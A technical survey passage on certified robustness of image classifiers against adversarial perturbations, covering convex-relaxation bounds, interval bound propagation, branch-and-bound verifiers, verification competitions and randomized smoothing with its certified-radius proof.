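The small network had two convolutional layers, the same architecture as Wong and Kolter's. The large one had four convolutional layers with more units in each, and the ResNet had four residual blocks. The radii are for ℓ∞ balls, and all the networks in this table were trained with 50 projections.

| Data set and radius | Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Robust error bound | Error on unaltered images |
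|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4,804 | 74 | 4.99% | 1.37% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 28,064 | 667 | 3.67% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 6,244 | 48 | 52.75% | 38.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 62,464 | 466 | 46.59% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 46.11% | 31.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 6,244 | 48 | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 78.22% | 71.33% |

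Training ran for 60 epochs, or about 28 hours for the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

On MNIST, the best previous bound was Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. Wong and colleagues got 4.48% with the same small network, trained on the exact bound as in 2017. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the training settings, such as starting at a radius of 0.01 and raising it gradually to 0.1, rather than from scale.

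The progress on CIFAR-10 was larger. Wong and colleagues report 80% as the best earlier error bound at radius 2/255, and their ResNet lowered it to 46%. But that radius lets each pixel value change by only two brightness steps, and the network still misclassified almost a third of unaltered photographs. At 8/255, the usual radius in work on attacks, it classified only 29% of unaltered images correctly, and 22% correctly with a certificate. Mądry and colleagues' uncertified network had kept 46% accuracy under attack at that radius.

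Wong and colleagues' experiments stopped at CIFAR-10 and did not include ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in a thousand classes. In a footnote, they concede "the irony of a paper with 'scaling' in the title" that stops there. They add that their networks were more than ten times larger than any that others had certified, and that they emphasized how the method's computational requirements grow.

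### Why the bound leaves capacity unused

A larger network should be able to learn more, but at 8/255 the ResNet improved on the small network's bound by only one percentage point, with 17 times as many hidden units. The large network did worse than the small one, at 83.43%. Wong and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. For a network with one hidden layer, the attacker's term in the bound is

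$$\varepsilon\lVert\nu_1\rVert_1=\varepsilon\lVert W_1D_1W_2\rVert_1$$

where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights and D₁ holds the ReLUs' factors from the backward pass. Minimizing the loss therefore also pushes down the absolute values of products of the weights. Statisticians use a similar penalty on purpose when they want a model with few nonzero weights. The slope of an absolute value stays the same all the way down to zero, so the penalty pushes just as hard on a small weight as on a large one. Any weight that improves the fit by less than it costs ends up at exactly zero. The penalty grows with ε, so it is four times as strong at 8/255 as at 2/255.

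Wong's 2020 dissertation, *Provable, Structured, and Efficient Methods for Robustness of Deep Networks*, shows the effect in a small MNIST network. Most weights in the network's convolutional filters are close to zero, and some filters are all zeros. For a typical digit, about 90 of the 100 units in the last hidden layer stay off throughout the norm ball, so they keep the bound tight but contribute nothing to the classification.

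Extra capacity helped somewhat on MNIST. Going from two convolutional layers to six lowered the bound from 5.28% to 4.20%. Widening a two-layer network eightfold lowered it from 6.51% to 4.79%, but doubling the width again raised it to 5.27%, which Wong and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

### Cascades and the flaw in their certificates

If one network cannot use its capacity, training several in a cascade might help. The first network trains on all the images, and each later one trains only on those that the earlier networks could not certify. A new image goes through the networks in the same order, and its label comes from the first network that can certify its own prediction.

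| Data set and radius | Network type | Single network: bound / clean error | Cascade: published bound / clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4.99% / 1.37% | 3.13% / 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11% / 31.72% | 36.41% / 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22% / 71.33% | 70.95% / 70.77% |

Clean error, the error on unaltered images, more than doubled on MNIST and rose by four points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. Wong and colleagues expected some increase, because a cascade brings the two error rates closer together.

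The published bounds for cascades do not hold. Each certificate is correct for the network that issued it, but an attacker can change which network's answer the cascade uses. Suppose inputs are points on a line and an attacker can move them by up to ε = 1. Network 1 labels every point below 1.5 "three" and every point above it "eight", while network 2 labels all points "eight". The input 0 is 1.5 from network 1's boundary, so network 1 certifies "three" and the cascade returns that label. If the attacker moves the input to 0.8, network 1 still predicts "three" but cannot certify it, because the boundary is only 0.7 away. The cascade then uses network 2, which certifies "eight". The cascade has now certified different labels for two points less than ε apart.

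In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a pair of inputs like this to prove that a cascade can be unsound even if every network in it has a sound certificate. They conclude that all published certified accuracies for cascades are invalid. The results for single networks are unaffected.

They also attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, using PGD to search for a nearby image that the earlier networks cannot certify and that a later network labels differently. The cascade of small MNIST networks had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.07% on test digits at radius 0.1 (the released networks score slightly differently from the published table). Under attack, its accuracy fell to 17.51%. The best single network in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 94.94%, so adding the others removed most of its robustness. The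 later networks were trained only on the few digits left over from the earlier ones, which probably made them easy to attack on other digits.

The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10. The cascade of large networks at 2/255 had a claimed certified accuracy of 64.87% and an accuracy under attack of 58.15%, still above the 52.65% certified for its best member. Accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the best single network for seven of the fifteen cascades tested, all seven on MNIST, though Mangal and colleagues write that this is "almost always" the case. A stronger attack might do more damage to the CIFAR-10 cascades too. The ℓ∞ ResNet cascades behind the 36.41% and 70.95% figures were not tested, because the released versions contained only one network each, but the proof still removes the guarantee.

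Two years earlier, Wong's dissertation had added a check to the procedure that refuses a certificate if any network consulted predicts a different label from the first. In the example, the cascade would give no certificate at 0.8, because network 1 predicts "three" and network 2 predicts "eight". The check ensures that two inputs within ε of each other can never receive certificates for different labels. The earlier of the two certifying networks must predict the same label at both inputs, and the check requires the other network's label to match. An attacker can still turn a certified answer into a refusal. The dissertation reprints the 2018 results unchanged, so they do not show how much the check would reduce certified accuracy.

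Mangal and colleagues proposed a weighted vote as a sound alternative. It certifies a label only if the certified votes for it outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. When they chose the weights that worked best for the released networks, nearly all the weight went to a single network. In fourteen of the fifteen cases, the vote certified as many test images as the best network alone.

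## Why tighter bounds did not bring certified training to large networks

Wong and colleagues' larger networks had gained little, so an obvious next step was to tighten the bound by optimizing the dual values instead of setting them by a fixed rule. This helped less than one might expect, and networks trained on a much looser bound could often be certified on more inputs.

### The limit of relaxing each ReLU separately

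Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out how much a better bound of this kind could achieve. They considered all methods that replace each nonlinear unit separately with a convex set, including interval arithmetic, Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin and CROWN. The triangle is the smallest such set for a ReLU, so the tightest of these bounds comes from a linear program that uses the triangle for every ReLU, with the best l and u that the same relaxation can find for each unit. They also proved that the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLUs, has the same best value as this linear program, so it gives no tighter bound.

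The two-unit example from earlier reaches this limit. Its l and u are exact and its dual values are the best possible, yet the bound on the margin is 0.5 and the true value is 1.5.

Computing the tightest bound for a real network requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for l and one for u, before the final ones for the margins. Salman and colleagues ran these on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The exact solver, from Tjeng and colleagues, had a limit of one hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the true error is known only to within a range.

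| Training | Radius | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Tightest relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, Wong and Kolter's bound was at least 37 percentage points too high, and the best possible relaxation lowered it by only ten points. For the network trained on the dual bound, the excess was less than four points to begin with.

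Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius at which each network is safe, using ten images from each data set. For networks with standard or adversarial training, PGD's estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could certify on MNIST, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Some of that gap may come from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

Methods outside the family can do better. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the limits on h can depend on the individual inputs. In the two-unit example, this gives h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, so the sum is at most 2 and the worst margin comes out at exactly 1.5. The fast version of this method beat the strongest possible algorithm within Salman and colleagues' family.

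All of this concerns verifying a network that is already trained. Salman and colleagues pointed out that a training method might still produce networks on which a loose relaxation is accurate, and they gave an example.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks with plain interval arithmetic, the method that put the worst margin of the two-unit example at −0.5. Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores each layer's intervals as a list of centers μ and a list of half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

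$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU simply acts on both ends of its interval. There are no backward passes from individual units, and the whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD training. Wong and colleagues' method needed two minutes, even with random projections.

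Used naively, the interval bound is so loose at the start that training is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimized a mixture of two losses:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{unaltered}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{worst case}}$$

They started with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered it to ½ while raising the radius from zero to its target. Raising the radius gradually proved necessary.

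The next table compares the robust error bounds for Gowal and colleagues' networks and Wong and colleagues' best single networks. Gowal and colleagues certified their networks twice, once with intervals alone and once with a mixed-integer solver.

| Data set and radius | Wong and colleagues | IBP, intervals alone | IBP, solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
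| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST and at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, IBP had the better result even without the solver, so the improvement came from training rather than a better verifier. At the smaller radius of 2/255, it did worse even with the solver. Gowal and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, Wong and colleagues' method is more effective at small radii.

Training also made the intervals much tighter. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, they certified an accuracy only half a percentage point below what the solver could prove. When Gowal and colleagues plotted the intervals as boxes for a toy problem, the boxes shrank during training toward the set of outputs an attacker could reach.

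IBP also made certified training feasible for much larger networks. The largest for CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden units, and another, with 1.8 million, was trained to classify ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, its robust error bound was 93.87%. This was better than the 99.9% error from always guessing one class, but the network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for an ordinary network. Randomized smoothing soon produced far more useful certificates on ImageNet, though for ℓ2 balls.

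### Why gradient descent struggles with tight bounds

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations, then certified each result at radius 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. Their tightness score, which is higher for tighter relaxations, reflects how many images a relaxation certifies over a range of radii on a network with no robust training.

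| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous loss | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | No |
| CROWN on top of intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | Yes |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | Yes |

The hBox relaxation uses an interval only where a ReLU is undecided and keeps the exact linear relation everywhere else. On any network, it certifies every image that plain intervals certify, and perhaps more. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best network for intervals. Training with hBox nevertheless produced a worse one, so the problem must be in the search for good weights. Wong and colleagues had blamed the penalty their loss puts on the weights, while Jovanović and colleagues examined whether the loss jumps and how sharply it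 can bend.

A single unit is enough to show both. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let w be a weight that training can adjust within the same range. The unit computes h = max(x + w, 0), and the output is h + 1. The lowest output is 1 for every w, because h = 0 when x = −1.

CROWN bounds an undecided ReLU from below with either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ a, whichever fits more closely for the current l and u. When the weight w rises from just below zero to just above it, CROWN switches from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ a, and the bound on the output drops from 1 to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. A large network can have such a jump at every undecided ReLU.

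Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, because its lower line always runs parallel to the triangle's upper edge. In the example, the bound is (1 + w²)/2, a smooth curve that equals ½ at w = 0. The curvature comes from the slope u/(u−l), where both u and l depend on the weights, and it compounds from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest power that can appear in the formula for the bound when the first layer's weights move along the gradient. Intervals have a sensitivity of 1, so their bound consists of straight pieces. For Wong and Kolter's relaxation, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a sensitivity of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. That is a worst case, and real curves may be much simpler, but such a function can have many local peaks where gradient descent gets stuck.

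The five relaxations differ in many ways, so the table alone is weak evidence about jumps. A more controlled experiment started from IBP and loosened its intervals by a set amount, either smoothly or with jumps. The versions with jumps were always strictly tighter than the smooth one. At one setting, the smooth version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, as expected from its tighter bounds, but a version with a thousand times as many jumps reached only 57.0%.

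Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations, but changes that removed the jumps often made the bound looser or more sensitive, and none of the modifications beat IBP. IBP was not the best method in every case, since CROWN on top of intervals slightly outperformed it on one Fashion-MNIST network, 41.1% to 40.4%.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the problem directly by smoothing the loss. The leading methods instead make the interval bound unsound on purpose. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two strongest. SABR runs PGD to find a harmful change, then propagates intervals through only a small box around it rather than the whole norm ball. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss under a PGD attack. Neither guarantees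 an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to produce the certificates after training.

### Splitting ReLUs once training is over

A verifier that works on a finished network does not change the weights, so jumps and curvature do not hinder it. It can also take minutes on a single image. Salman and colleagues had suggested combining relaxations with branch and bound, a search that splits undecided ReLUs into their two states and bounds each case separately.

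Suppose the constant in the two-unit example is 2.5 instead of 3.5. The true worst margin is then 0.5, but the triangles give −0.5 and no certificate. Branch and bound proceeds as follows:

1. Split the first unit. If it is off, h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is finished.
2. If the first unit is on, the relaxation of the second still gives −0.5, so split the second unit too.
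3. If both are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, h₁ is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5 either way.

Every case is positive, so the input is certified. A complete search always reaches an answer, but the number of cases can double with each split, so it is very important to compute the bound for each case quickly.

Older verifiers split the problem into cases and solved a linear program for each one. Fast methods like CROWN run on GPUs but could not use the condition that each split adds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang, Kolter and colleagues, 2021) solved this with one extra multiplier, β, for each split.

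To see what β does, change the margin to 2.5 − h₁ + h₂ and take the case where the second unit is on. Then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the triangle for the first unit gives

$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;1.5+\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac32x_2$$

Over the whole square of inputs, the lowest value is −0.5, at (−1, 1). That point does not belong to this case, because the second unit's input there is −2 and the unit is off. Wang and colleagues subtract β(x₁ − x₂), with β at least zero. While the unit is on, x₁ − x₂ is not negative, so the subtraction cannot raise the expression, and the bound remains valid for any such β. With β = ½ the expression becomes 1.5 − x₂, whose lowest value is 0.5, the true worst margin.

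This again uses weak duality, as in Wong and Kolter's first paper, but the verifier now improves both its multipliers and the slopes α of the lower lines with a few gradient steps. It can also tighten l and u for each case, so it can get tighter bounds than a linear program that keeps them fixed. Wang and colleagues report that it was up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs on a CIFAR-10 benchmark. If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still sound. With early stopping, the method certified more images than a semidefinite verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

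### Networks that may abstain

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi Rezaabad and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, relaxed what a certificate has to prove. They added an "abstain" class to the classifier and trained it with interval bounds. The certificate then guarantees that no allowed change to the input makes the classifier choose a wrong class, but an attacker may still make it abstain when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

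Such a guarantee can hold where an ordinary certificate fails. Suppose that an attacker controls x between −1 and 1, that the correct class leads a wrong class by 1 + 2x, and that the abstain class leads the same wrong class by 0.5 − x. Either lead can be negative, but never both at once. One third of the first lead plus two thirds of the second equals ⅔ for every x, and this weighted average can be positive only if at least one of the leads is positive.

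Here the network learns where to abstain, whereas Wong and Kolter's detector checked for a certificate after the fact. A drawback is that the network may also abstain on unaltered images. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) showed that, for problems with two classes, an abstain option makes a classifier more robust only by worsening its ordinary performance, no matter where it abstains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) tried several abstain classes. In a toy example, adding a second abstain class cut the error from 0.34 to below 0.1, but training could also produce two identical abstain classes, which gave no benefit.

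### Bounding how fast the output can change

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), a separate Carnegie Mellon group led by Matt Fredrikson used the Lipschitz constant instead of relaxing ReLUs. This constant is a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Kd. If the margin at an image is larger than Kε, no change of ℓ2 length up to ε can reverse the prediction.

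Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid K. In the two-unit example, the first layer stretches vectors by at most √2, the ReLUs by at most 1 and the output weights by at most √2, so K = 2. For an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the certified margin is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which happens to be exact. In a deep network the product is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

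Leino, Wang and Fredrikson therefore trained the network to keep K small relative to its margins. They also added an abstain class, which the network predicts whenever the margin is too small for a certificate. Since K depends only on the weights, certifying a new image takes a single pass through the network. Fredrikson's group has since applied the approach to ImageNet, for small ℓ2 balls.

### Certificates and verifiers in 2026

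The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN, the tool built on Beta-CROWN, won in 2021. It won again in July 2026, settling 3,164 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, a newcomer whose developers had AI write the program, came close behind with 3,108. The best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined fast linear bounds on GPUs with branch and bound.

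The competition also revealed errors in the verifiers. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times. Relying on a certificate means assuming that the software is correct, and in the longer term the organizers want tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

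Some of the networks in the competition are very large. One image classifier has 138 million weights, though in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The transformers have just two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

The networks with state-of-the-art certified accuracy are small by comparison. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

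| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
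| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 has clearly improved since 2018, when Wong and colleagues' best single network reached 54%. At 8/255, it has risen only about three and a half percentage points in the eight years since Gowal and colleagues reached 32% in 2018.

Kaulen and colleagues came to the same conclusion after tuning old and new methods equally thoroughly. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best choices for higher accuracy on unaltered images. They also found that published scores are too high, because researchers commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, every method did worse.

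Verification has become a bottleneck. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their selection of SABR networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 227 hours and the same networks ranked best, so they recommend that researchers train networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit. Width makes the problem worse. At 2/255, the wide network in the table has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on one image in seven. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60% to 75%, compared with 66% to 73% for the standard network, so it is not yet known which is more robust.

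## How Gaussian noise yields a certificate

All the certificates described so far depend on tracking an attacker's change through the layers of a network, and they become looser or slower to compute as the network grows. In February 2019, Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the network as a black box. They built a second classifier from the network's predictions on noisy images and certified that classifier instead.

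### A majority vote over noisy copies

The base classifier f is usually a neural network, but it can be anything that assigns a class to an input. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the class that f would choose most often if x were covered in random noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The same σ applies to every image.

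This noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. The certificates at that noise level have a radius of at most 1.9. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones. When an attacker moves an image by much less than σ, the noisy copies of the original and altered images come from almost the same distribution, so the votes cannot change much.

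Others had used noise as a defense without proving anything about it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proved the first guarantee and trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a computation, and they applied it to pixels instead of personal records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the argument in two steps: differentially private scores are stable when the input changes slightly, and adding noise makes the scores private. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, then proved a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both guarantees were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always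 more robust than they indicated.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

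The formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that p_A is at least 0.90. The runner-up then has at most 0.10, and because Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −Φ⁻¹(0.90), the formula simplifies to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$$

With the same numbers, Lecuyer and colleagues' guarantee gives a radius of about 0.20, and Li, Chen and colleagues' gives about 0.52.

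A larger σ increases the radius directly, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p_A. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds for networks of any size or architecture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which still uses this certificate, notes that because of this black-box property, smoothing works with any classifier without modification.

### The worst possible base classifier

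The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes, A and B. For a fixed change δ, X is a noisy copy of x and Y is a noisy copy of x + δ. The only assumption about f is that it labels X as A with probability at least p_A. Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that meets this condition and labels Y as A least often. If even that classifier labels Y as A more than half the time, then so does every other classifier that meets the condition, including f, and adding δ to x doesn't change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

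Designing this worst classifier means choosing a region of inputs to label A. The region must contain a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, but as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible. The best points to include are therefore those that are likely under X and unlikely under Y. The ratio of the two probability densities at a point z is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

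This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

Among all regions with the same share of X, the half-space has the smallest share of Y. Let t be the value of the ratio at the half-space's boundary. Any other region with the same share of X must leave out some points inside the half-space, where the ratio is at most t, and include points outside it, where the ratio is above t. This swap leaves the share of X unchanged and increases the share of Y. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used this argument in 1933 to find the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

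The rest is a calculation in one dimension:

1. The half-space must contain a share p_A of the noise around x, so its boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
2. The attacker moves the center of the noise toward the boundary by the length of δ.
3. The share of noisy copies still labeled A is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

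With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a change of length 0.5 lowers A's share from 90% to 61% in the worst case, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. A's share falls less for other regions. Suppose f labels an input A if it lies within 0.82 of x along the direction of δ, on either side. This band also contains 90% of the noisy copies of x, but it still contains 74% after x moves 0.5 in that direction.

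With more than two classes, the worst classifier labels one half-space A and labels another B, on the side the attacker is moving toward. As the attacker moves, A's share falls and B's share rises until they are equal at R. The formula has a factor of ½ because both shares change at once.

Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They showed that if p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, like the one Fredrikson's group computed from a network's weights, but it depends only on the noise, so it is the same for every network.

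### What "tight" assumes

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight. For every change longer than R, some base classifier (the one with the half-spaces) has the same p_A and p_B at x but makes the smoothed classifier choose a different class after the change. Therefore, no analysis that uses only these two probabilities can certify any change outside the ball. The ℓ2 ball follows from the shape of Gaussian noise rather than from a threat model chosen in advance.

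The result assumes that we know only the two probabilities about f, so a particular smoothed network may still be robust just outside the radius. Smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and R is the exact distance to its decision boundary, so a perturbation just larger than R can fool it.

A smoothed classifier can be completely robust and still receive a tiny certified radius. Suppose inputs are points on a line, σ = 1, and the base classifier f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns A for 54% of noisy inputs, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But noisy inputs are most likely to land in the B band when x is at its center, so moving x in either direction only increases A's share, and the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere.

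Cohen and colleagues used a version of PGD to attack a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images that it had classified correctly and certified. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. The true radii may often be larger than the certified ones, but a stronger attack might have succeeded more often. The attack did not directly target the smoothed classifier's vote, a flaw that Salman and colleagues later corrected.

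### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would require knowing the network's answer to every possible noisy copy of the image. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. Their PREDICT algorithm classifies an image, and their CERTIFY algorithm computes a radius. Both algorithms have a failure probability α that the user chooses, and Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.

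PREDICT works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies of the image and count the votes.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes and test whether the gap between them could be chance, as if each vote were a coin flip.
3. If the test's p-value is at most α, return the winner. Otherwise, abstain.

With 100 noisy copies of the input, PREDICT returns a class if the votes split 70 to 30 but abstains if they split 60 to 40. The probability that it returns a class different from g's prediction is at most α.

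CERTIFY needs a more precise estimate:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and guess that the most common class is A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, using a standard method for proportions called the Clopper–Pearson interval.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

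The second batch has to be new because reusing the votes that selected the class would overestimate the share of a class that won by luck. For a lower bound of 0.90, A needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes.

CERTIFY treats all the remaining probability as belonging to one runner-up class instead of estimating p_B separately. This can make the certified radius much smaller. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and no other class has more than 0.1, the theorem allows a radius of 0.38, but CERTIFY gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually do go mostly to one class, so the reduction is small in practice.

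The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. The limit grows slowly with more samples, from 1.5σ with 100 copies to about 4.3σ with a million.

CERTIFY has to count every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies before the vote. If A wins 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all noisy copies were both kept and labeled A. The proof applies to the 9%, so a radius computed from 0.90 may be wrong.

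### What the guarantee leaves open

Unlike the certificates from convex relaxation, this one is probabilistic. Each run of CERTIFY has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. The user can reduce this chance by lowering α, with little effect on certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also derived a correction for possible errors across a test set. For 500 images, it lowers a measured certified accuracy of 49% to a lower bound of 48% that holds with 99.9% confidence.

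The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so running the underlying network once on the original image, without the noise and the vote, gives no guarantee. Knowing that the defense is random does not help an attacker. Athalye and colleagues had broken a defense based on random resizing by averaging over many random draws. The smoothing theorem already applies to the average over all possible noise, so that tactic cannot succeed within the certified radius.

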